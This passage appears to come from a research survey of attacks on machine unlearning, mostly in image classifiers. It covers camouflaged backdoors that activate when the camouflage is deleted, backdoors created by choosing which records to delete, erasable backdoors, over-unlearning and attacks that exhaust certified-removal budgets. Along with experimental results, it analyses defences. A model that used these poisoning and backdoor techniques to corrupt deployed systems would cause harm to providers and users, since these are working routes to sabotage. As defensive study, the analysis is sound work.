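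Hu and colleagues tested these alterations against the first-order update of Warnecke and colleagues and against fine-tuning on random labels. The user needed only the predictions that any customer can see. Mixing images took little computation but did not work on every dataset, so Hu and colleagues developed the boundary method.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, measured how far accuracy can fall when the attacker has full access to the model. They made barely visible changes to between 10 and 100 training images, then submitted the altered images for unlearning by gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, ten altered images lowered test accuracy by an average of 80 percentage points more than the unaltered images did. On ImageNet, ten images lowered it by 35 points and 100 images by 88 points.

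Two variants of gradient ascent gave almost no protection, although both use the retained data to preserve accuracy. The submitted images did not have to resemble training data. Ten images that started as random pixels lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data by 67 percentage points.

None of this would work against a provider who retrained. An altered image was never in the training data, so there is nothing to leave out. If the provider assumed the altered image referred to the original and left out the original instead, the effect would be the same as an ordinary deletion. Over-unlearning is therefore the clearest case of a risk that comes from approximation itself.

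### Checking requests against stored records

A provider could try to confirm that each submitted record was in the training data. If storage is limited, it can keep a short fingerprint of each image and compare new requests with these. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because an honest user may submit a compressed copy. Huang, Liu and colleagues found that this tolerance also lets slightly altered images through, whether the provider compares fingerprints or pixels.

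They propose a better check for providers who keep the training images. The provider uses the submitted image only to find the closest stored image, then unlearns the stored one. The attacker's alterations never enter the update, so this should also stop the attacks of Hu and colleagues. However, the check can't help a service without training data, and such a service has the most reason to choose a method that needs only the forget set.

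An attacker can still choose which genuine records to delete. Huang, Liu and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and unlearned each one by gradient ascent. A normal set left an error rate of 3.8% on the retained data, but the worst set left 30.9%. They also found that the choice of records matters for exact unlearning, especially when the forget set is large. Some loss is unavoidable. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out that even a correctly retrained model may perform worse because it has less data to learn from.

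### Creating a backdoor by choosing genuine records

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, used chosen deletions to give a model a backdoor even though its training data contained no trigger. The attacker contributes ordinary, correctly labelled records. After training, the attacker searches jointly for a small subset of those records to have deleted and a faint pattern to use as the trigger. Once the provider has unlearned the subset, adding the pattern to an image should make the model give the attacker's chosen label.

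A variation on the one-weight model shows how deleting ordinary records could have this effect. Suppose w belongs to a faint pattern that occurs naturally in 100 ordinary records, half labelled +1 and half labelled −1. With the usual penalty of w², training gives w = 0. If the provider deletes five records with each label, their gradients cancel and the weight does not move. If the attacker instead requests the deletion of ten records labelled −1, retraining gives 20/182 ≈ 0.11, because the other 90 records still keep the weight near zero. A first-order update gives 20τ, which is 0.5 at a rate of τ = 0.025. The attacker's choice of records determines which way the weight moves, and the excessive rate moves it more than four times as far as retraining would.

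Liu and colleagues tested three approximate methods: the first-order and second-order updates of Warnecke and colleagues, and UnrollSGD. UnrollSGD adds the deleted records' gradients, calculated at the initial weights, back to the trained weights. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with 91.0% clean accuracy before unlearning.

| Method | Attacker's share of the training data | Share of the training data deleted | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
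|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 10% | 2.1% | 72.3% | 87.1% |
| First-order | 50% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 78.9% |
| Second-order | 10% | 2.7% | 64.7% | 88.8% |
| Second-order | 50% | 4.3% | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| UnrollSGD | 10% | 2.2% | 58.1% | 89.1% |
| UnrollSGD | 50% | 3.1% | 85.8% | 80.6% |

The attack needs a lot of data. Even the smallest share in the table is 5,000 images, and the attacker asks to delete at least about 1,000 of them. Di and colleagues used about 300 camouflage images in their main experiments on the same dataset.

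It is also hard to tell how much of the success comes from unlearning. For comparison, Liu and colleagues deleted random records and used a random pattern, which succeeded about 2% of the time. This changes both parts of the attack at once, so it does not separate their effects. A carefully chosen pattern can mislead a model that has never unlearned anything, and the researchers did not report how well their patterns worked before the deletion. The success rate did rise as they increased the unlearning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0015, which suggests that the update contributes something.

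Liu and colleagues did not test this attack against retraining. It would probably be weaker there, because it was less successful against the second-order update than against the first-order one. They suggest that the second-order update estimates the effect of a deletion more accurately and so changes the model less. If so, the attack depends partly on the error in the update.

In their second attack, the attacker first poisons up to 1% of the training images with a trigger, which creates a weak backdoor. These images all come from the target class and keep their true labels. The attacker then asks to delete genuine records chosen to strengthen the backdoor. This experiment is easier to interpret because the trigger is fixed in advance and the researchers measured its effect before unlearning.

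With 1% poison, the attack success rate was 37.4% before unlearning. After a first-order update, it rose to 58.4% if the attacker held 10% of the data and 86.3% if the attacker held half. Deleting the same number of random records lowered it to 31.2% and 26.7%, so the attacker's choice of records strengthened the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 86.1% in the smaller case and to 79.4% in the larger one, a drop a provider would probably notice.

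Liu and colleagues also tried the poisoned attack against SISA, which retrains the affected shards. They raised the poisoning rate to 3% and assumed that the attacker knew the individual shard models and which shards held the attacker's data. Chosen deletions still worked better than random ones. The attack can therefore succeed without any approximation. Much as with a concealed backdoor, deleting the records that most counteract the trigger strengthens the poison's effect.

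### Deleting the clean versions of poisoned images

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) also combines a weak trigger with the deletion of clean images. The attacker adds a nearly invisible trigger to some images from the target class and some from other classes, and keeps their true labels. Because the trigger appears with several labels, the model only weakly associates it with the target class. The attacker later requests the deletion of clean images from outside the target class, including clean versions of the poisoned ones.

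The researchers trained ResNet-18 models on four image datasets, with about 5% of the training data poisoned, and applied five unlearning methods. Three were Fisher forgetting, gradient ascent and fine-tuning on random labels. The other two were Bad Teacher and Boundary Unlearning. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set and a competent one on the remaining data. Boundary Unlearning shifts the boundaries between classes so that the model stops recognising a whole class. The table gives the attack success rates.

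| | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 27.7% | 26.5% | 28.3% | 27.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 84.1% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Fisher forgetting | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 94.2% | 89.1% | 88.5% | 81.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 47.6% | 84.3% | 78.6% | 84.1% |
| Random labels | 60.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |

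Every method made the backdoor stronger. According to Arazzi and colleagues, this happens because the update breaks the link between the trigger and the deleted images' true labels but leaves the trigger's link to the attacker's label intact.

The backdoor could also become active without any change in the trigger's weight. In the one-weight model, a weight of 0.3 is too small to change the label of an image whose other features contribute −0.5. If unlearning damages the model's knowledge of that image's class and the contribution shrinks to −0.1, the output becomes 0.2 and the attacker succeeds. Fisher forgetting fits this account, since on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on the deleted images from 78.8% to zero but hardly changed accuracy on the retained images.

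The attack might well fail if the provider retrained, because the model would still learn from the images that act as camouflage. These are poisoned images with true labels from outside the target class, and the attacker leaves them in the training data. This is an inference, since Arazzi and colleagues did not test retraining.

Their models were also inaccurate. Before unlearning, accuracy was only 70.8% on the retained CIFAR-10 images and 39.6% on STL-10, which has ten classes. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 91.0% on CIFAR-10 test images. A model that often misclassifies ordinary images may be easier to push towards the attacker's label.

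Arazzi and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 32% over Liu and colleagues' poisoned attack, but the comparison seems uneven. They used 5% poison, while the 45.0% success rate they quote for the earlier attack on a ResNet matches the figure Liu and colleagues reported for 0.5% poison.

### Using unlearning to erase a backdoor

An attacker may also want a backdoor to disappear after use, before anyone investigates. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published 2026) describes a backdoor designed for this purpose. It is active as soon as training ends, and the attacker removes it by asking the provider to delete some of the poisoned data. The researchers shaped the trigger to work well before unlearning and badly afterwards.

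On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images, and then deleted 250 of them. With a trigger designed for first-order updates, the attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 25.1% after a first-order update and to 4.4% after UnrollSGD. Clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 90.1% after the first-order update and to 82.9% after UnrollSGD.

Retraining would almost certainly have left the backdoor in place, because there would still be 2,250 poison images, or 4.5% of the data. When Song and colleagues trained models with different amounts of poison, the attack success rate was 89.9% at 3% poison and still 69.7% at 0.5%. Similarly, in the one-weight model with ten poison points and no camouflage, retraining gives a weight of 10/11 ≈ 0.91, and deleting one poison point lowers it only to 0.90.

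The approximate updates evidently removed far more than the influence of the deleted images, even for triggers not designed to be erasable. After the same kind of first-order update, the success rate of COMBAT, an existing attack, fell from 98.5% to 46.0%. These results look very different from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that several methods left the poison's effects largely intact even when the forget set contained all of it, but who did not test either of the updates that Song and colleagues used. Approximate methods can thus remove more or less than retraining would, and an attacker who knows which method a provider uses can plan around its errors.

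Checking requests against stored records would not prevent this attack, because the images in the request exactly match those in the training data. It also would not prevent the attacks of Liu and colleagues or Arazzi and colleagues. A provider might be able to recognise such requests in some other way.

### Making certified removal slow

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, describe an attack that leaves the model's predictions alone and increases the provider's costs. It exploits the certified removal method of Guo and colleagues, in which the provider has to retrain when the error budget runs out. Each deletion adds

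γ × ‖X‖ × ‖v‖ × ‖Xv‖

to the provider's running bound on the error, where v is the change in the weights, X contains the features of the retained records, and γ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change. Since v appears twice, a record that needs an update twice as large uses up four times as much of the budget. The attacker contributes slightly altered images that will need unusually large updates, then asks the provider to delete them one at a time.

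Marchant and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models, counting how many deletions the provider could handle before having to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 |
| All ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Human activity from phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 |

The poison hardly affected accuracy. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large weights, the provider had to retrain the model for 3s and 8s at every poisoned request. The attacker did not need the provider's training data. On the ten-digit task, an attack prepared with similar data reduced the average to 19.0 deletions, almost as low as with the provider's own data.

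The certificate remains valid because the provider retrains before the error grows too large. Checking against stored records does not help, since the altered images were in the training data. A stronger penalty makes each update smaller, so the provider's budget lasts longer. On the 3s and 8s, a stronger penalty allowed 512 poisoned deletions before retraining, but it lowered the accuracy of the model trained without poison from 95.4% to 92.6%.

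At worst, the attack makes the provider retrain for every request, as it would have without an approximate method, and waste the short time spent calculating each update. Methods that always run a fixed number of steps avoid this extra computation, but Marchant and colleagues warn that the attacker's records might then leave the deletion incomplete or the model in an unpredictable state.

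## What happened when concealed backdoors met approximate unlearning

In three studies, researchers used approximate methods to delete camouflage from image classifiers, and each study found that the deletion could activate the backdoor. The strength of the resulting attack depended on the unlearning method, its settings and how the attacker had made the camouflage, and it often differed from what retraining would have produced.

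Exact unlearning is the baseline for comparison. When Alam and colleagues removed the camouflage with SISA, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 17.89% to 99.31%. Across all their datasets and triggers, clean accuracy after the deletion was about 1.4 percentage points lower than with poison alone. The largest loss, about 3.5 points, came with the warping trigger, which needed the most poison. An approximate update that matched retraining would also restore the attack and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. If clean accuracy falls sharply, the update has changed the model in ways that retraining would not, and this damage may explain some of the rise in attack success.

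### Amnesiac unlearning of a targeted attack

The earliest and smallest test, by Di and colleagues, used the form of amnesiac unlearning that subtracts recorded training steps, followed by a few passes of ordinary training on the remaining data. Their attack targeted one chosen image instead of using a trigger. They tried five target images on CIFAR-10, with poison equal to 0.5% or 1% of the clean data and camouflage equal to 1%. With either amount of poison, the attack worked after the deletion on two of the five targets, and the camouflage had hidden it on both beforehand.

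With 1% poison and full retraining, the poison worked on all five targets in one set of trials and on five out of six in another. The camouflage had hidden it on four targets in each set. Retraining looks more reliable than amnesiac unlearning, but amnesiac unlearning's two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. With 0.5% poison, retraining activated the attack on only two targets out of six.

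Clean accuracy was about 76% after the deletion, compared with 91.3% for a model trained on clean data. The deletion was probably not the main cause, because accuracy was already 72.2% and 76.5% in the two settings while the camouflage was in place. A model this inaccurate will misclassify some target images by accident, but if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give a particular image the attacker's label less than 3% of the time. Two such accidents in five would be very unlikely.

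The experiment does not show that subtraction alone would have activated the attack, because the extra training may have contributed. The remaining data still included the poison, so this training pushed the model towards the attacker's label, much as retraining does. If 500 camouflage images were scattered at random over batches of 128, subtraction would undo about 72% of the training steps, and the model would have a lot to relearn during the extra training. Each run took about 200 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why the test was so small.

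### Triggers under PUMA and gradient-based updates

Huang and colleagues ran many more tests, using a backdoor with a trigger. They deleted the camouflage images with PUMA and with the first-order and second-order updates of Warnecke and colleagues. Their camouflage images carry the trigger and keep their true labels, as in the attack of Alam and colleagues. The attacker also uses a separate model to compute slight changes to these images that suppress the backdoor more strongly, so fewer of them are needed. On CIFAR-10, 200 camouflage images were enough to hide 600 poison images, whereas Alam and colleagues used five camouflage images for every poison image.

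The table gives attack success rates for a backdoor whose trigger is a small patch, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Before deletion | Retraining | PUMA | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% (93.3%) | 100% (93.5%) | 80.4% (89.5%) | 83.6% (90.5%) | 80.9% (91.1%) |
| MNIST | 29.4% (99.5%) | 100% (99.6%) | 81.5% (98.3%) | 89.0% (98.3%) | 89.1% (98.3%) |
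| Road signs | 22.2% (98.3%) | 99.9% (97.9%) | 81.5% (98.2%) | 80.2% (95.2%) | 80.3% (95.2%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.6% (55.6%) | 92.3% (56.1%) | 71.7% (50.1%) | 64.3% (50.0%) | 68.8% (51.0%) |

Every update activated the backdoor, though less completely than retraining did. On CIFAR-10, for example, retraining raised attack success by 78 points and PUMA raised it by 58.5, or 75% as much. Across the table, the updates raised attack success by 63% to 85% as much as retraining did. Two other networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results, with attack success between 81% and 90% after each update.

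Huang and colleagues state that attack success rose above 80% in all cases and that accuracy fell by less than four points, but their own figures for Tiny ImageNet show attack success of only 64% to 72% and accuracy losses of 4.5 to 5.6 points. The Tiny ImageNet model was weak to begin with, partly because they trained it without data augmentation. The paper also gives two clean accuracies for PUMA on road signs, 98.2% and 96.2%.

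The second-order update raised attack success on CIFAR-10 by 59 points here, but in *MUBox* the same kind of update left a CIFAR-10 model almost unchanged when used to delete random images. A method's failure to remove ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that it would leave camouflage in place.

### Why the design of the camouflage matters

Huang and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023). The earlier attack also camouflages its backdoor with correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, but it intensifies the trigger in those images instead of calculating changes for each image.

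Zhang and colleagues tested only full retraining and SISA. They call SISA approximate, but it retrains on the retained data and is exact by the usual definition, so they did not test approximate unlearning. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, with 300 poison and 100 camouflage images, retraining without the camouflage raised attack success from 0.45% to 77.66%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%. On average over four datasets, deleting the first half of the camouflage raised attack success by 9.6 points, and deleting the rest raised it by another 72.

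When Huang and colleagues reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 and applied approximate updates, the backdoor mostly stayed hidden. Attack success was 36.7% before the deletion and 100% after retraining, but only 50.1% after PUMA and 52.5% after a first-order update. The updates produced between a fifth and a quarter of the rise from retraining, compared with at least three quarters for the newer camouflage. They put the difference between the two attacks' success rates after approximate unlearning at about 20 percentage points, though it was about 30 on CIFAR-10 and between 16 and 20 on road signs and Tiny ImageNet. The two attacks can't be compared this way on MNIST because the older camouflage did not hide the backdoor there at all.

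Both attacks reached 100% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, so the poison was equally effective. The results differed because the updates removed different amounts of the camouflage's influence. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues chose their changes using influence functions, which estimate a record's effect on the model from its gradient and the inverse Hessian. PUMA and the second-order update use much the same estimate to remove a record, so deleting images chosen for their large estimated influence should also cause a large update.

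If so, an attacker who plans for approximate unlearning has an advantage over one who assumes that the provider will retrain. Di et al. and Alam et al. expected that camouflage made for retraining would also work against approximate methods. They were only partly right, since the older camouflage gave the attacker a backdoor that worked about half the time.

### Unlearning rates and the size of a request

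The results also depend on the strength of the provider's update. When Huang and colleagues deleted camouflage from a CIFAR-10 model at the highest update rates that had left clean accuracy intact for ordinary images, attack success could stay above 90% with PUMA and rose to around 70% with the first-order update. These figures differ from the 80.4% and 83.6% in their main results. With either method, a provider who chose the strongest update that seemed safe based on clean accuracy would have activated a backdoor that worked on most triggered images.

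For comparison, they retrained models after deleting only some of the camouflage. Attack success was 32.8% after deleting half of it, 70.6% after deleting 80% and 86.9% after deleting 90%. By interpolation, PUMA's 80.4% corresponds to retraining without about 86% of the camouflage, and the first-order result corresponds to about 88%. The updates had therefore removed most, but not all, of the suppression.

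They also divided the 200 camouflage images into four batches of 50 and deleted one batch at a time. The next table compares attack success after each deletion with attack success after retraining. Two of the retraining figures are interpolated from results for other amounts of camouflage.

| Camouflage images deleted | Retraining | PUMA | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
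| 50 | about 25% | 25.9% | 51.5% |
| 100 | 32.8% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
| 150 | about 61% | 82.2% | 24.4% |
| 200 | 100% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

With PUMA, the backdoor's activation rate was close to retraining's after the first batch, then rose above it and finally fell below it. The first-order update activated the backdoor on half the triggered images after one batch, hid it again after two, and activated it more strongly after four. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% throughout the first-order sequence, so it would have given the provider little sign of these swings. An attacker who looked only at the final result might conclude that the first-order update had imitated retraining, even though it had sometimes moved the model in the opposite direction.

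Deleting clean images along with the camouflage weakened the attack. When Huang and colleagues deleted all 200 camouflage images together with 800 clean ones, attack success was 74.8% after PUMA and 67.7% after the first-order update. With 4,800 clean images in the request, it was 67.1% after PUMA and 19.7% after the first-order update, slightly below its level before the deletion. Retraining would probably still have restored the backdoor, since most of the clean data and all of the poison would have remained. A provider that combines many deletion requests into one first-order update could therefore accidentally leave this backdoor inactive.

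The attacker does not need to know the provider's network. Huang and colleagues prepared camouflage with three different networks and used it against three others, some of the same type. After PUMA, attack success ranged from 74.8% to 90.0% over the nine combinations. They also tried a trigger called Narcissus, which is optimised to resemble the target class in the features the model uses. Its attack success after the deletion was 96.3% under retraining, 97.8% under PUMA and 84.5% under the first-order update.

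They tested LIRF in a different setting, where a model keeps learning from new data and gradually forgets a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, attack success had fallen to 50% about 20 passes after the last poison entered the training data. Deleting the camouflage with LIRF or a first-order update raised it to around 70–80%, and it stayed above 50% for about 80 more passes. This shows that unlearning can revive a fading backdoor. Because the backdoor had been active before the deletion, the experiment does not test whether LIRF would activate one that camouflage had kept hidden from the start.

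### Strong activation with a larger loss of accuracy

In a July 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues also activated backdoors with PUMA and first-order updates, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell much more than Huang and colleagues had reported. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, both the poison and the camouflage images keep their true labels, and the trigger differs slightly from image to image. The attacker prepares both sets by simulating the provider's training and unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the training data included about 500 poison images (1%) and 1,500 camouflage images (3%), and the attacker asked the provider to delete 250 of the camouflage images.

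Attack success rose from 13.74% to 86.99% after PUMA and from 12.67% to 87.87% after a first-order update. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 81% and 83%, respectively. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, attack success rose from 13.80% to 80.74% after PUMA and from 14.35% to 82.13% after the first-order update. Clean accuracy fell by 13.5 and 6.7 points, respectively. Each figure is an average of three runs.

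Zhao and colleagues also adapted three other attacks to the same conditions. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after each method. They added simple camouflage made with random noise to Sleeper Agent, an existing backdoor attack. The version of Arazzi and colleagues' attack in the table deletes only records used in training.

| Attack | SISA | PUMA | First-order |
|---|---|---|---|
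| Zhao and colleagues | 8.9% → 89.0% | 13.7% → 87.0% | 12.7% → 87.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 14.7% → 89.3% | 17.4% → 84.2% | 17.4% → 54.1% |
| Sleeper Agent with camouflage | 37.6% → 99.4% | 42.8% → 67.6% | 42.8% → 62.5% |
| Arazzi and colleagues | 15.8% → 76.7% | 21.3% → 52.3% | 21.3% → 39.5% |

SISA changed clean accuracy by no more than about one percentage point in these tests. Clean accuracy was between 79% and 83% after PUMA and between 72% and 85% after the first-order update. Only the attack tuned on simulated unlearning did about equally well under all three methods. The other attacks gained much less from a first-order update than from SISA, which again suggests that an attacker has to prepare for the method the provider will use.

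The first-order result for the attack of Huang and colleagues, 54.1%, is much lower than the 83.6% they reported, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues used a patch trigger on poison images with false labels and deleted all the camouflage, while Zhao and colleagues used a different trigger on poison images with true labels. The two groups also applied the first-order update differently, one with altered copies of the deleted images and one without. Any of these differences could have weakened the activation, so the lower figure does not contradict the higher one.

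The attack of Arazzi and colleagues may well work against exact unlearning too. Attack success rose more under SISA, an exact method based on retraining, than under either approximate method (last row of the table). Arazzi and colleagues did not include retraining in their own experiments, and there were reasons to expect the attack to fail under it.

### Whether damage explains the rise

Clean accuracy fell by about ten points, so the update may have broken the model and caused triggered images to get the attacker's label only as a side effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues applied the same first-order update to other images and other models.

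| Training data | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | Random clean images | 3.9% → 7.3% | 93.7% → 86.3% |
| Clean images and poison | Random clean images | 60.7% → 83.6% | 92.5% → 85.7% |
| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Clean versions of the camouflage images | 12.7% → 36.8% | 93.4% → 86.8% |
| Clean images, poison and camouflage | Camouflage images | 12.7% → 87.9% | 93.4% → 83.2% |

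In a model trained without the poison, the update reduced clean accuracy by seven points, but the trigger still hardly worked. The attack therefore requires a model that has already learned the backdoor, and damaging an ordinary model is not enough.

The most informative control used the same model and deleted the same number of images, but these were clean versions of the camouflage images, without the trigger or the camouflage pattern. Attack success rose by 24 points, about a third of the 75-point rise from deleting the camouflage itself. The remaining 51 points seem to depend on the camouflage's specific content. This split is approximate because damage to the model and the loss of suppression could reinforce each other.

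In the model trained with poison but no camouflage, unlearning random clean images raised attack success from 60.7% to 83.6%. The update had no camouflage to remove, so it must have strengthened the backdoor in some other way. It may have weakened the features the model uses to recognise ordinary classes, making it easier for the trigger to change the model's prediction.

When Huang and colleagues applied the first-order update to a request containing 4,800 clean images, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.5%, nearly as large a drop as Zhao and colleagues saw, but attack success did not rise. Accuracy loss on this scale therefore does not always release a concealed backdoor. In the main tests by Huang and colleagues, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose by about 60 points while accuracy fell by less than four. Those results are better evidence of restored influence, because there was less damage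 that could account for the rise.

### Falling short of retraining and going beyond it

To know whether an update was faithful, a provider needs to compare it with retraining on the same data. Huang and colleagues made this comparison and found that their approximate updates generally had less effect than retraining. The figures from Zhao and colleagues suggest that their updates had more effect than retraining would have.

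Zhao and colleagues' model had an attack success rate of 60.7% when trained on poison without camouflage. Retraining after deleting every camouflage image should give about the same rate. The first-order update gave 87.9%, 27 points higher, even though the attacker had asked to delete only 250 of the roughly 1,500 camouflage images.

Retraining with the other 1,250 would probably have left the backdoor mostly hidden. Zhao and colleagues trained models with different amounts of camouflage, keeping the poison at about 500 images. The next table shows attack success before and after the first-order update, assuming they deleted their usual 250 images each time.

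| Camouflage images | Share deleted | Before update | After update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | all | 35.1% | 79.6% |
| 500 | half | 30.8% | 83.1% |
| 1,000 | a quarter | 21.8% | 85.6% |
| 1,500 | a sixth | 12.7% | 87.9% |

A model newly trained with 1,250 camouflage images should fall between the 21.8% and 12.7% in the third column. Retraining should also produce a weaker backdoor when more camouflage stays in the data. After the update, however, the backdoor was strongest where the largest share of the camouflage remained.

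The one-weight model shows how this can happen. With four poison and four camouflage points, retraining after deleting one camouflage point gives a weight of 0.125. A first-order update uses only the gradient of the deleted point, which is 2 at w = 0. At an unlearning rate of 0.4, the update moves the weight to 0.8, the same value that retraining would give if all four camouflage points were deleted. The three remaining camouflage points don't hold the weight back, because the update doesn't use their gradients.

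The SISA results of Zhao and colleagues are harder to explain. SISA retrains the affected models on the retained data, which still included about five sixths of the camouflage, yet attack success reached 89.0%. The attacker had evidently prepared separate triggers for each unlearning method, so the 60.7% for poison alone may not apply to the SISA experiment. The experiment also split the data between two models, but neither difference explains why so much remaining camouflage failed to suppress the backdoor. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues retrained after deleting a fifth of the camouflage, attack success on CIFAR-10 rose only from 21.9% to 24.3%. Retraining fully on the data of Zhao and colleagues, with the same 250 images removed, would show how much of the activation comes from the approximate update.

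If the SISA figure is reliable, the attack works just as well under exact unlearning, and approximation contributes little to it. If the models trained with different amounts of camouflage are better evidence, the approximate update activated a backdoor that retraining would have left hidden. The attack is a practical concern either way, but in the second case the provider could have avoided it by retraining.

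The studies by Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues contradict the idea that approximate methods are generally too weak to activate a concealed backdoor. They support the view of Di and colleagues and Alam and colleagues that the attack can work, but give less support to the reason those two groups expected it to, because the updates activated backdoors while overshooting or undershooting the retrained model by a wide margin.

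### Certified methods, language models and federated training

None of these studies tested a certified method, since PUMA and the gradient-based updates have no certificate for the networks used. The results therefore do not confirm or refute the minimum probabilities that follow from ε and δ. Testing those probabilities would require running both certified unlearning and retraining many times, with the camouflage samples as the forget set.

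The experiments also cover only image classifiers. Wang and colleagues' test of TrajDeleter extends the evidence to controllers trained on recorded behaviour, but not to language models. When Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to unlearn a "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2, they deleted the poison, whereas in a concealed attack the camouflage is deleted. These studies also leave out federated training, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the provider only the resulting updates. The provider may never see the camouflage images, and would then have to remove their influence from the shared model without them.

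A language model may appear to have unlearned some information but produce it again when a prompt contains a trigger. This is a separate problem from concealed backdoors. Here the deletion has failed, and the trigger brings out the information that remained, whereas a concealed backdoor becomes active because deletion has weakened the camouflage that suppressed it. The image experiments provide little evidence about failed deletion, since a model can completely lose the camouflage's influence and still respond to the attacker's trigger.

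## Whether a certificate still applies to a deletion of this size

If a certificate has a small ε, the backdoor returns about as often after unlearning as after retraining. This holds only if ε covers everything the attacker asks to delete, and concealed attacks involve deleting many records. In CIFAR-10 tests, Huang and colleagues deleted 200 camouflage images and Zhao and colleagues deleted 250. Guo and colleagues, however, formally define certified removal for a single record.

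### From one record to two hundred

Suppose a method has a certificate of ε for one deletion, and the provider uses it to delete two records in turn. After the first deletion, the model's distribution is within ε of retraining without the first record. Hsu and colleagues note that two close distributions stay as close if they go through the same processing, so the second update gives a result within ε of what it would give starting from a model retrained without the first record. That outcome is within ε of retraining without either record. The two gaps add up to 2ε, and k deletions give kε. A certificate of 0.1 for one record becomes 20 for 200 records.

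Let R again be the probability that retraining gives a model with an active backdoor, and let U be the same probability for unlearning. The table shows the lowest possible value of U when R is 98% and each deletion has an ε of 0.1, ignoring δ.

| Records deleted | ε for the whole set | Minimum for U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 94.6% |
| 32 | 3.2 | 50.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.0000002% |

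With δ included, the guarantee is even weaker. Making k deletions multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 4.6 billion for 200 deletions at ε = 0.1. If δ starts at 0.00001, it ends far above 1, so the certificate provides no guarantee.

To get ε = 1 for 200 records this way, the provider would need ε = 0.005 for each record. Guo and colleagues made this kind of adjustment when they compared their method with full differential privacy on images of house numbers. They trained the private network at a tenth of the final ε to support ten removals.

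These minimums are worst cases. A method could remove all 200 records almost perfectly, but nobody could infer that from its single-record certificate.

### One budget for many deletions

The removal algorithm of Guo and colleagues keeps the same ε for a whole sequence of deletions as long as the accumulated error stays within the budget. Compared with deleting one record, the worst-case error is up to 200 times as large when 200 records are deleted one at a time and about 40,000 times as large when they are deleted in one batch. In tests with batches of ten, however, the bounds calculated from the data grew roughly in proportion to the number of records deleted.

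The attack therefore stays within the certificate if the budget is large enough to delete all the camouflage. The scene classifier of Guo and colleagues could handle more than 10,000 deletions. In the tests by Marchant and colleagues on handwritten 3s and 8s, the budget lasted for 132 ordinary deletions at one setting and 1,640 with a penalty ten times as strong. Deleting camouflage may exhaust the budget sooner, because larger updates use more of it and Huang and colleagues designed their camouflage to have a large estimated influence.

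The attack can still succeed if the budget runs out, because the provider then retrains on the remaining data, which includes the poison. If some camouflage is still waiting for deletion, the provider removes it later with a new budget. The attacker gets either a retrained model or one provably close to it.

### Certificates for a whole forget set

Sekhari and colleagues define their certificate for every forget set of up to m records, so nobody has to multiply ε by the number of deletions. Basaran and colleagues and *Beyond Uniform Deletion* also state their guarantees for sets of records. Larger sets require more noise instead. In the method of Sekhari and colleagues, the standard deviation of the noise on each weight is

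σ = (2ML²m² / (λ³n²)) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where n is the number of training records, λ is the minimum curvature of each record's loss, L is the maximum length of its gradient, and M limits how quickly the curvature changes.

For 200 deletions from 50,000 records, with M = L = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.155 if λ is 0.1 and about 155 if λ is 0.01. A σ of 155 would make most models useless. Whether a certificate for 200 records is usable therefore depends on the curvature λ, which the provider can increase with a stronger penalty on large weights.

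Sekhari and colleagues define a method's deletion capacity as the largest number of records it can delete while the unlearned model's loss on new data exceeds the best possible model's by no more than 0.01 on average. They measure this extra loss for the most harmful forget set of up to that size.

A provider can delete more records than the capacity and still certify the deletion at the same ε, but the model may become too inaccurate to use. The capacity also depends on the training records being independent draws from the distribution the model will face later. Poison and camouflage records violate this assumption, so an attacker can undermine the accuracy guarantee, but the closeness guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one.

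Sekhari and colleagues prove that some tasks limit deletions to a fixed fraction of the data. Their proof uses two data distributions with slightly different averages. An adversary deletes records until the retained data looks the same in both cases, so no method can tell which average is correct. Concealed attacks need much smaller deletions, since 200 images are 0.4% of CIFAR-10.

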